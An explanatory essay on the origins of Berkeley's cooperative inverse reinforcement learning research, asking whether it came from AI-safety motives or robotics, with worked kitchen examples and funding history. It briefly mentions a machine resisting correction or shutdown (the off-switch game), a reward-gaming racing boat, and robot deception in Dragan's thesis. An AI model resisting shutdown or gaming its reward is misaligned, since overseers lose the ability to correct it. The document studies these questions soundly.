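# Safety motivation and robotics lineage in Berkeley's reward-inference research

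## What it would mean for a result to lack safety motivation

Reward inference is artificial intelligence research in which a machine estimates what a person wants from what that person does, says or designs. A small group at the University of California, Berkeley, published three results in it between 2016 and 2018. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot that share a goal only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such a robot has a reason to let the person turn it off. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the goal an engineer writes down only as evidence of the goal the engineer had in mind.

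Five names recur. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced the center's launch grant in August 2016. Anca Dragan comes from human-robot interaction. L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, a conference biography, gave her goal as "to enable robots to work with, around, and in support of people". She has since become director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her FAR.AI profile, *Anca Dragan*. Pieter Abbeel had published on learning from demonstrations since 2004 and also worked at OpenAI by the time of the off-switch paper. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, is first author of all three papers. Smitha Milli joined for the reward-design paper and later went to Meta's research group FAIR, according to Yale FDS's *Smitha Milli*.

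Their papers are hard to classify as either safety or robotics work. The cooperative paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. It also cites a 2013 paper by Dragan and a robotics colleague on how a robot should move so that an onlooker can tell what it is about to do.

Anyone estimating what AI safety funding achieves has to classify such work as either safety research or robotics. If it counts as safety research, safety donors can take some credit for it. If it counts as robotics, it becomes evidence that useful safety results appear without anyone aiming at them, in which case the funding had less counterfactual impact than it seems. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, grant or motive.

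### A robot in the kitchen

The three papers all describe problems as Markov decision processes, which a cooking example can explain. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that helps a person cook one of two meals. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes.

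A Markov decision process for this kitchen has five parts. The states are the possible counts of prepared units of each ingredient on the worktop. The actions are to prepare one unit of an ingredient or to do nothing. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The horizon is the number of steps before the task ends. The reward function assigns a number to each state, such as 1 if the worktop holds exactly the ingredients of the soup and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

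The formalism defines good behaviour once a reward function is in place. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the reward-design paper that it "provides no information about where this reward function comes from". Somebody has to write the reward function, and people write it badly. For example, a robot rewarded for each tomato it chops will chop every tomato in the house.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way round this. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, whereas IRL starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function under which it would score well. Russell sketched the idea in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. In the kitchen, the robot observes what the person prepares. If she prepares meat, the robot learns nothing, because both meals need it, but if she prepares a tomato,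 the robot can tell which meal she wants, provided that she never makes a mistake.

People make mistakes, and a robot that assumed they didn't would treat a single slip as proof of what they want. Researchers usually handle this by modeling the person as "noisily rational" (or "Boltzmann-rational"), meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones are still possible.

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

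Here $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, soup or sandwich; $s$ is the present state; and $Q(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ now. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how rational she is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfection. Suppose the worktop already holds one unit of bread and one of meat, the only choices are a tomato or more bread, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With $\beta = 2$, a person who wants soup goes for the tomato 88% of the time. A robot that began with even odds on the two meals would, after one tomato, put 88% on soup, and later evidence could still move it. (In the off-switch paper Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by $\beta$ instead of multiplying, so that there a small $\beta$ means a rational person.)

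This noise makes the person and robot less likely to cook the right meal. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a similar kitchen with four recipes and a robot that used ordinary IRL. The pair cooked the right meal 71% of the time when the person was perfectly rational, 46% at $\beta = 5$, and 24% at $\beta = 1$, about the same as guessing among the four recipes.

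*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls this the standard model of human decision-making, now in the context of training language models on people's comparisons between answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification that assumes only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. The maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in nothing further about her choices, is then the formula above, with a lower $\beta$ for a larger shortfall.

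*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but objects that noise does not cover all the ways people fail to act optimally. Someone who forgets the bread every time, for example, is making a systematic error. This may matter less in practice, because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that the model approximates many known systematic biases, as long as the robot also learns $\beta$ from the person. It found that assuming too high a $\beta$ was especially harmful.

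### Three things people mean by safety

The kitchen robot can be unsafe in different ways. One is physical, and it concerns anyone who stands near a robot. When the robot's arm is holding a knife, for example, it has to stop if a child reaches across the worktop.

Reliability is another possible motivation. The robot did well in the kitchens where its engineers tested it, but it may make an expensive mistake in someone else's kitchen, with an ingredient they never considered. The reward-design paper describes many failures of this kind, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points and never won the race.

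The remaining worry is that a machine much more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from theirs, might do irreversible harm and might prevent anyone from correcting it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) lists possible harms in a single sentence, from property damage through loss of life to "potentially catastrophic threats to humanity", and cites Bostrom only for the last.

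"Safety motivation" means doing research in order to reduce large-scale harm from advanced AI. Wanting to keep a robot arm from hitting people does not qualify.

Some of the Berkeley researchers would dislike so sharp a distinction. Fisac and colleagues call the short-term and long-term challenges "inherently coupled", and predict that robots which understand their users will help with the general problem. Malik and colleagues argue that the harm from a wrong goal tends to grow with the capability of the machine pursuing it, so the clumsy cook and the catastrophe differ in degree. They may well be right, in which case a single theorem can help with both. But a result's usefulness doesn't tell us why anyone looked for it, or whether somebody else would have found it.

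### Five tests

Five questions can be put to any paper in this area:

1. What purpose do the authors declare?
2. Why did they take up the question?
3. Where did their methods come from?
4. Who paid?
5. Would people without the safety motive have reached an equivalent result, and how much later?

Declared purpose is the easiest to check because it appears in the abstract and introduction. It is also the easiest to adjust, because authors write introductions with referees and funders in mind. An introduction can also declare two purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in the cooperative paper that a solution would matter for AI's long-term relationship to humanity and would also help in designing usable systems, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. Counting citations to Bostrom would miss the off-switch paper, which opens with the risk from a misbehaving AI system but does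 not cite him.

The authors' reasons are closer to what "motivation" means, but they are private, and people reconstruct them afterwards. In *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a July 2025 talk, Dragan traces her interest to an intuition from her doctoral years that what a machine should optimise is a deeper and harder question than how it should optimise. That interest is curiosity about objectives, and it predates the Berkeley papers. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) instead describe a duty on AI researchers to ensure that the future impact of their work is beneficial. A paper by four people may therefore have several motives, and its motivation then depends largely on who brought the question. An institution's mission doesn't establish its members' motives either. CHAI (2022) aims for provably beneficial systems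 over which humans retain control even as those systems approach or exceed human-level decision-making, but a roboticist could join just to work on provably beneficial systems.

Methods are easy to trace but are the weakest evidence of motive, because researchers with different aims use the same ones. Malik and colleagues adapted existing algorithms for planning under uncertainty. Fisac and colleagues took their model of the human from psychology, where R. Duncan Luce had published a general form of the choice rule in 1959. Such borrowing does show how easily researchers with the same tools but other aims could have reached a result. At Berkeley, however, some of the safety-minded authors also belong to the older technical tradition, since Russell and Abbeel helped develop IRL.

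Acknowledgements name a paper's funders but seldom give each one's share. Fisac and colleagues thank the US Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and CHAI, but the list doesn't show which of the three the work could have done without. Fellowships are even harder to tie to a particular paper, because they pay for a person, whatever that person writes. Milli held one from the National Science Foundation and another from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that launched CHAI.

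Donors care most about whether an equivalent result would have appeared anyway, and no document answers that directly. The evidence has to come indirectly from earlier work that came close, independent rediscoveries, and what other researchers with the same tools were working on. The noisily rational model is an unusually clear case. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, several groups "with different motivations" converged on it in papers from 2007 and 2008. If any one of those groups had not published it, the field would still have had the model, perhaps a year later. That delay is the speed-up, meaning how much earlier the result arrived because of the group's work.

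Most cases are less clear, because they depend heavily on what counts as an "equivalent" result. A rival team that builds a robot that asks before it acts has matched the behaviour, but hasn't proved when asking is worthwhile. Nearly every result would have arrived anyway if the standard for equivalence is loose, and almost none would have if it is strict. Anyone who estimates the speed-up has therefore chosen a standard, even if they don't state it.

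### An invented case

A hypothetical doctoral student publishes a method for a robot that puts away dishes. If the robot is too uncertain about how much its owner cares about an object, it asks before moving it. The only harm her paper mentions is broken dishes. She tells her friends that she picked the problem because she had read *Superintelligence* and wanted a small case in which a machine defers to a person. Her planning algorithm is standard in robotics. An appliance maker paid for the hardware, and a foundation that worries about AI risk paid her stipend. Eight months later, a laboratory abroad with no interest in advanced AI and no knowledge of her paper submits nearly the same algorithm.

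The work is ordinary robotics research in its stated purpose and methods, but her reasons for doing it make it safety research. Both robotics and safety funders supported it. The evidence from the laboratory abroad suggests that her motive led to the result eight months sooner.

A majority vote among these answers would be meaningless because they answer different questions. A historian who wants to know why the paper exists should go by what she told her friends. The foundation should consider the eight months, and also ask whether the appliance maker would have covered her stipend if nobody else had. Even the evidence from the eight months could fail. If it emerged that someone in the laboratory abroad had read her preprint, the second paper would no longer show that the result was coming anyway.

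## Models of assistance built before the Berkeley papers

In 2007, nine years before the Berkeley work, a group at Oregon State University with no stated interest in advanced AI published a closely related conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Fern and colleagues described a machine that watches a person pursue a goal, guesses the goal and helps, and they suggested using it to organise tasks for knowledge workers and to help people with dementia. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave the full account in a paper of the same title. They complained that the builders of assistants for email, calendars and travel each used separate methods, which made it hard to build on one another's work, and they wanted a common theory. Their funders were the US defence research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office.

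### A goal the assistant cannot see

In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli add a second actor to the Markov decision process and call the result a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In the kitchen example, the person and the assistant take turns, and either may do nothing. The person picks a goal from a finite list before the first turn and keeps it until the task ends. The assistant sees the worktop and everything the person does, but not the goal, which is the only unobserved part of the state.

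Both actors share the same reward, defined from the person's point of view. Assistance games also have this feature, so the idea of a machine whose only objective is the person's own predates the Berkeley papers.

The assistant also needs a model of the person. This is $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ if her goal is $g$. Fern and colleagues start from the noisily rational formula and can then adjust it to each user's habits. Every time she acts, Bayes' rule updates the assistant's belief about her goal:

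$$P(g \mid O_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi(a \mid s,g)$$

Here $O_t$ is everything the assistant has observed up to time $t$, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Goals that make her action likely gain weight. The assistant then scores each kind of help $h$ it could give:

$$H(h) = \sum_g P(g \mid O_t)\, Q_g(s,h)$$

$Q_g(s,h)$ is the total reward to expect from help $h$ if the goal is $g$. The assistant picks the help with the highest score.

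Suppose a person is making either soup or a sandwich, and a robot assigns equal probability to each. It can help once, by fetching tomatoes or bread, and then she finishes alone. The right ingredient saves her two actions, but the wrong one adds three because she has to put it back. If $p$ is the probability that the ingredient is right, fetching it saves $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ actions on average, while doing nothing saves none. At even odds, fetching would add half an action on average, so the robot should do nothing.

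Now suppose that she first opens the left-hand cupboard. She does this 80% of the time when she wants soup and 40% of the time when she wants a sandwich, and otherwise opens the right-hand one. The robot's belief in soup rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.67$$

Fetching tomatoes now saves a third of an action on average, and fetching bread would lose 1.33, so the robot fetches tomatoes. If she had opened the right-hand cupboard, the probability that she was making a sandwich would have been 75%, and fetching bread would have saved 0.75 of an action. Averaged over both cupboards, the robot saves her half an action per meal.

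The robot never asks which meal she wants. When it has several turns, the calculation of $Q_g$ treats the goal as known from the next turn onward, so asking has a drawback and no benefit. Fern and colleagues accepted this because a person's first few actions usually reveal her goal. They thought a little look-ahead would let an assistant weigh whether to ask a question, but they did not test this.

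Finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-complete, which in practice rules it out for large problems. But Fern and colleagues proved that an assistant can make few wrong offers in tasks where a wrong offer does no harm and the person always accepts a useful one. The assistant offers whatever help suits the largest share of the goals still possible, and each rejected offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. With 226 equally likely folders on a computer, it would make at most seven wrong offers before reaching the right one.

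### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect things such as wood or gold, and had to open a door at each step unless the assistant had already opened the right one. They needed 339 actions with the better version of the assistant, while a perfect player without help would have needed 750, an average saving of 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, they cooked from eight recipes, and the better version cut 3,188 actions to 1,175, an average saving of 64%. The comparison with a perfect player probably understates the savings, because real people take detours.

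A third test used a simulated user to replay 810 requests to open or save a file. With the assistant, the user reached the right folder in an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 for an existing purpose-built predictor and 2.6 for the Windows default. The gain over the predictor was modest, and the simulated user accepted every shortcut that helped.

In the kitchen game, Fern and colleagues barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring is irreversible. They added that restriction by hand, but the expected-value scoring rule can produce some caution by itself. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses puzzles with locked doors to compare the rule with a helper that picks one goal at random, with probabilities set by its belief, and pursues it. When the quickest route to the likelier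 goal would have made the other unreachable, the expected-value rule kept both within reach. It failed on a problem where the belief was wrong, while the random helper sometimes succeeded.

### Steering a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), from Carnegie Mellon University, applied nearly the same model to a person steering a robot arm with joysticks. Steering this way is tedious because the input is noisy and a joystick often controls fewer directions than the arm can move in. Many earlier systems guessed the most likely target and blended a movement toward it with the person's command, but they often gave little help until the guess was fairly certain. Javdani and colleagues instead averaged over all the possible targets. Their arm can help even when two objects are equally likely targets, by moving forward if that is on the way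 to both.

"Hindsight optimisation" is another name for the scoring rule in Fern's model. Javdani and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the person's commands. They updated the robot's belief from those commands alone, because a robot that counted its own movements as evidence would grow more confident in whatever it already believed.

Ten people with experience in robotics used the new system and an older one, which followed a design by Dragan and Srinivasa, to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The new system was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021). Yet participants' average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for the old system to 7 for the new. This preference for the old system was not statistically significant, and ten people with robotics experience do not represent the public well. But participants also reported feeling more in control with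 the old system, and one complained that the new one seemed to have a mind of its own.

Javdani and colleagues were surprised, because earlier studies had found people willing to give up control for speed. They treated the complaint as a user satisfaction problem that a better cost function might fix. The National Science Foundation, DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Okawa Foundation funded their work. Their paper, like Fern's, does not mention large-scale harm from AI.

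### Motion that gives away its goal

Dragan's doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon reversed the roles, so that the robot had the goal and the person had to guess it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what a watcher who knows the goal would expect, and legible if a watcher who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. These can conflict. If two cups stand side by side, a direct reach for the right-hand one is predictable but ambiguous for much of the way. Swinging the arm out to the right is less efficient, but it lets the watcher tell early which cup the robot will pick up.

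Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned this into a planning method. They assumed the watcher expects the robot to move efficiently, as the noisily rational model predicts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the watcher assigns to each goal at each moment. The planner starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the probability of the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the movement. Without a constraint, the planner can exaggerate the motion indefinitely, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped how inefficient the path could become.

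They tested seven paths online, with 297 usable responses. Each watcher stopped a slow video on feeling sure of the goal, and scored higher for being right sooner. Scores peaked at a moderate cap, and looser caps brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident with the moderate cap than with either the direct path or the most exaggerated one, which made more of them suspect that the robot was heading for neither goal. (For one of the follow-up comparisons the paper prints a p-value of 0.45, which does not fit its t statistic of 2.43 and is presumably a misprint.)

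A robot that moves legibly teaches an observer its goal, giving up some efficiency to make the goal easier to infer. Dragan and Srinivasa wanted this for people and robots that share a workspace, such as a person and a robot clearing a dining table together. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extended the mathematics to gestures, deception and assistive teleoperation.

### What the models leave out

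Fern's and Javdani's models both treat the person as part of the environment, with a policy that the designer supplies or the machine estimates, so she has no reason to teach. In the cooperative paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the key difference from their own game, where the human is a second decision-maker who can choose to teach. They also describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of their game in which the unknown is a particular goal state. This description is slightly too narrow, because Fern and colleagues allow a goal to affect the reward in any way.

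In the soup example, suppose the person always opened the left-hand cupboard first for soup and the right-hand one first for a sandwich. The robot would then always fetch the right ingredient, saving her two actions per meal instead of half an action. Even if the habit added half an action per meal on average, she would still be better off by one action. The hidden-goal calculation treats her policy as fixed, so it cannot be used to recommend the habit. If she found the habit herself, an assistant that kept learning her policy would eventually learn it too, but the theory gives no reason to expect her to find it.

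*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the same point as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The conclusion the robot should draw from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done with a different goal. Solving the game means choosing her policy and the robot's together.

The older models also leave out correction. A player in the door game can ignore an open door, and a joystick user can push against the arm, but neither model includes an action that switches the machine off or changes its objective. Neither can therefore be used to study whether the machine would resist. Javdani's arm tends to follow commands because its designers wrote a penalty for disobedience into its cost function. The off-switch game models when a machine would have an incentive to accept shutdown without such a penalty.

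Both models also need a complete list of goals. If the person is making an omelette, the robot still divides all its belief between soup and a sandwich. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to supply the list and that they do not know how an assistant could learn it by observation.

### How large a step remained

Both groups had noticed that their models were close to a game in which the human teaches. Fern and colleagues wrote that their model assumes a person who is oblivious to the assistant, and that it would be interesting to relax this assumption if the problem stayed tractable. They cited a more general framework from 2004 in which each agent models the other's beliefs. Javdani and colleagues acknowledged the same assumption and hoped to remove it by extending their model to a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which is the form the cooperative paper used a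 year later. Srinivasa co-authored both the joystick paper and the legibility papers, so one robotics laboratory already had a model of the hidden goal and the mathematics of informative action, with no apparent safety motive.

Although the step had been noticed, Fern's group kept modelling the person as oblivious to the assistant from 2007 to 2014. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), which extends the joystick work to people and robots working side by side, still relies on hindsight optimisation and a given model of the user's policy. *NOPA* (2023), on assistants for the home, also assumes that the assistant can observe the world but not the person's goal. Engineers could evidently build useful assistants without modelling assistance as a game, so they had less reason to adopt that approach quickly.

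Dragan's move also spoils the comparison. She knew the mathematics of informative action as well as anyone in robotics, and by 2016 she was at Berkeley, where she co-authored the cooperative paper. Nobody can know what she or her former colleagues would have written if she had joined a department without Russell. It seems reasonable to guess that the teaching game would have appeared a few years later, given how explicitly Javdani and colleagues had announced the next step. These papers provide no basis for a similar estimate about the shutdown question, since none of their authors was working toward it.

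## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the person who needs help as a second player in a game. Their work addressed two flaws in the plan of having a robot watch someone, learn her reward function by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and act on it. First, a robot that watches a person reach for coffee every morning would learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of raising the person's reward, so that what it learns about her affects only how it pursues that goal. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person works as efficiently as she would with nobody watching, but the quickest way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone to make it. Ordinary IRL doesn't account for what a good teacher would do, such as explaining the steps, pointing out the spare supplies and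 letting the robot try.

### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game adds a second player and a hidden reward parameter to a Markov decision process. Its parts are:

- $S$, the states, and $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the transition rule, which now depends on both players' actions
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- $\Theta$, the possible reward parameters, here soup and sandwich
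- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the parameter is $\theta$
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability of each combination of starting state and parameter
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a starting state and a parameter $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both see the state and act, and each sees the other's action. They then receive the same reward. The best solution is the pair of policies for the human and robot with the highest expected total reward.

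The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. But both the human and the robot get more reward when the robot is better informed, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

### Only one secret

Cooperation between players who know different things is among the hardest planning problems. General algorithms for it take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, because each player may act on a long private history and a plan has to cover every combination of histories.

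A CIRL game has only one private fact, the value of $\theta$, and it never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could borrow a technique from control theory. The technique introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. Before each move, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare a tomato if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to what she wants. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. This POMDP has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ states. With two meals, that is twice the number of possible worktops. In a general cooperative game, the state would also have to include each player's history.

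The best policies therefore need only the current state and the robot's current belief about $\theta$, so neither player has to remember how the robot came to that belief.

The remaining problem is still difficult because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. Malik and colleagues pointed out two years later that there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ of them. If the human can prepare any of three ingredients or do nothing, there are 16 rules for two possible meals and 4,096 for six, and the coordinator has to consider each rule in combination with each of the robot's actions. The coordinator is also hypothetical, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that programming a person to follow her half of the plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they thought the calculation might help to train people as teachers.

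### Paperclips and staples

The paper's example can be solved by hand. A person wants office supplies and values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The robot starts by treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

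The robot will get no more information, so it should act as though $\theta$ were equal to the average of its belief. Suppose the person makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each if it lies in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. A robot that sees two staples knows that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. A staple is then worth 5/6 on average, so 90 staples are worth 75. Fifty of each would be worth 50 whatever she prefers, so the robot makes staples.

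An expert who thinks only of her own two items makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 1/2 and two paperclips whenever it is above, and has no reason to make one of each unless it is exactly 1/2. If $\theta$ is 0.49, her two staples are worth 1.02. The robot infers an average $\theta$ of 1/4 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot would have concluded that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 4.1 more to her than the 90 staples, for a total of 51.

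The same comparison shows where she should switch. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper switching point is 51/92, or about 0.554. At equilibrium, she makes one of each when $\theta$ is between these two points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best reply to a robot that expects one. The proof needs only one such game and doesn't measure how much teaching helps. In this game, the band between the two switching points covers 11% of possible preferences, and teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to 69.27 when averaged over all possible preferences.

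### Five hundred reward functions

Their experiment gave a better idea of the size of the effect. A simulated human drives a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random state and drives itself. The reward for a square depends on its distance from several points whose positions the human and the robot both know. Each point (a "feature") has a weight between −1 and 1, which the robot has to learn.

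The expert drives straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is and little else. The instructive demonstrator picks a path $\tau$ by a different rule:

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The vector $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. The vector $\phi_\theta$ is the feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with preferences $\theta$, and the second term penalises a path whose totals differ from these. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to convey her preferences to the robot. On a map with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, and the robot inferred the rewards much more accurately.

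Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of weights and compared the two kinds of demonstration with 3 features and with 10. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. Instructive demonstrations did better on regret and on two measures of the estimate's accuracy (p < 0.0001 for each). The advantage in accuracy was larger with 3 features, probably because fewer weights are easier to teach. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderately noisy human. The robot learns nothing from driving it assumes is random, but if it assumes the driving is perfect, it cannot distinguish between the many sets of weights that share the same best path.

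The experiment used a simulated human who knew the robot's algorithm and planned her path around it. It showed that teaching would help, but did not test whether real people would teach. Malik and colleagues later ran a pilot study that suggested people do teach when they work with a robot, but they called it very preliminary.

### A change of direction in 2014

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" mentions both the long-term future of AI and the design of usable robots in its introduction, so its stated purpose does little to settle whether safety or robotics motivated it. The rest of the paper is just as divided. It opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose operation people cannot interfere with. The conclusion recommends the game as a framework for designing human-robot interaction algorithms, then returns to Wiener and ends with the hope of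 machines that "provably converge to the right purpose".

Hadfield-Menell's later accounts of why he took up the question are less divided. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), he said he had begun his doctorate in robotics. Towards the end of his first year, his advisor returned from a sabbatical and started talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later, Hadfield-Menell made value alignment his main subject. In a second interview with the institute, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he put his advisor's return at the start of his second year and said the advisor had suggested an entirely new research direction. The cooperative paper was their first attempt at AI safety research.

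The student was in his fifth year in April 2018, so his first year would have ended in mid-2014, and the dates in the two accounts may be only a summer apart. The accounts differ more in pace, since one describes a gradual conversion over a year and the other a sudden change of plan. Both can be true if the advisor changed direction at once and the student took longer.

He did not name the advisor in either passage, but it was almost certainly Russell. Hadfield-Menell said in 2018 that he and Russell had started by asking what it would mean, in theory, to do value alignment well. Russell was on sabbatical in Paris in 2014, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). He told Quanta that he used to learn his choir music on the metro on the way to rehearsal, and on one of those journeys, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*,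 he had the idea that a robot's success should depend on understanding what people truly prefer. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, sets the story on a winter evening. His concern about advanced AI may be older. Time's profile *Stuart Russell* describes his preoccupation with the question "What if we succeed?" and his campaign against autonomous weapons, which began after an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013.

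Russell and the student both date the change to the same year, and both say that Russell brought the question to Berkeley. Their agreement makes Russell's account more credible on these points, though he told the story of his revelation on the metro six years after the event.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell said the game makes it possible to study the limits of what people can deliberately communicate about their goals. When the interviewer said he had not found those limits in the paper, Hadfield-Menell agreed that they were probably not there. He said they were part of the motivation that was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

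In this remark he was talking specifically about the difficulty of explaining goals to increasingly advanced systems when people can convey only a limited amount. General safety concerns did get through peer review, since the published introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Still, the remark is a reason to think that the paper understates its safety motive, and it counts against classifying papers by their introductions.

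Hindsight could have distorted all of this. Each of Hadfield-Menell's interviews was for an audience worried about AI risk, and the Future of Life Institute had also helped to pay for the paper. He admitted in 2019 that his view of what the paper represents had changed, and that he had come to see it as a new definition of rationality for AI systems, one that judges the human and the robot together. His account of the paper's origin, however, stayed nearly the same from 2018 to 2019.

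There is also some evidence from the time in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016), which gives the institute's summary of a $342,727 grant to Russell for a project on value alignment. According to the summary, AI systems benevolent towards humanity would need to know what humans want, and the proposed method is for them to learn it from observation. The summary is slanted because it was written for a safety funder, but it was not written in hindsight. Together with the citation of Bostrom, it makes it unlikely that anyone added the safety motive afterwards.

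Readers of the interviews could easily overlook how much robotics contributed. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that when he worked on motion planning, his job had been to make sure that the robot's tests and experiments captured what he wanted. In 2019 he described how a designer writes an objective, watches what the robot does, and rewrites the objective, a skill that graduate students teach one another but published papers seldom mention. CIRL brought this routine work into the theory. But he also said that nobody in the laboratory had needed to study it formally, because mistakes there did little harm. On his account, he encountered the problem in robotics and decided to formalise it because of the prospect of more powerful systems.

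The methods all came from outside AI safety. The coordinator came from decentralised control, the robot's learner was a standard IRL algorithm from 2008, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their instructive demonstrations to Dragan's legible motion. The acknowledged funders were mixed and included DARPA as well as CHAI and the Future of Life Institute.

### Solving the game after 2016

The 2016 paper defined the game but solved only tiny or approximate versions of it. The people who worked on better solutions described their work in quite different ways.

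Fisac and colleagues kept robotics and safety together in 2017, listing both value alignment and human-robot interaction among their keywords. They replaced the perfectly rational human with a noisily rational one who considers how her actions will change the robot's belief. The robot interprets her actions accordingly, and the solution is a pair of strategies that fit each other. In a kitchen task with four recipes, this method raised the success rate from ordinary IRL's 46% to 97% at $\beta = 5$ and from 38% to 70% at $\beta = 2.5$, but only from 24% to 29% at $\beta = 1$.

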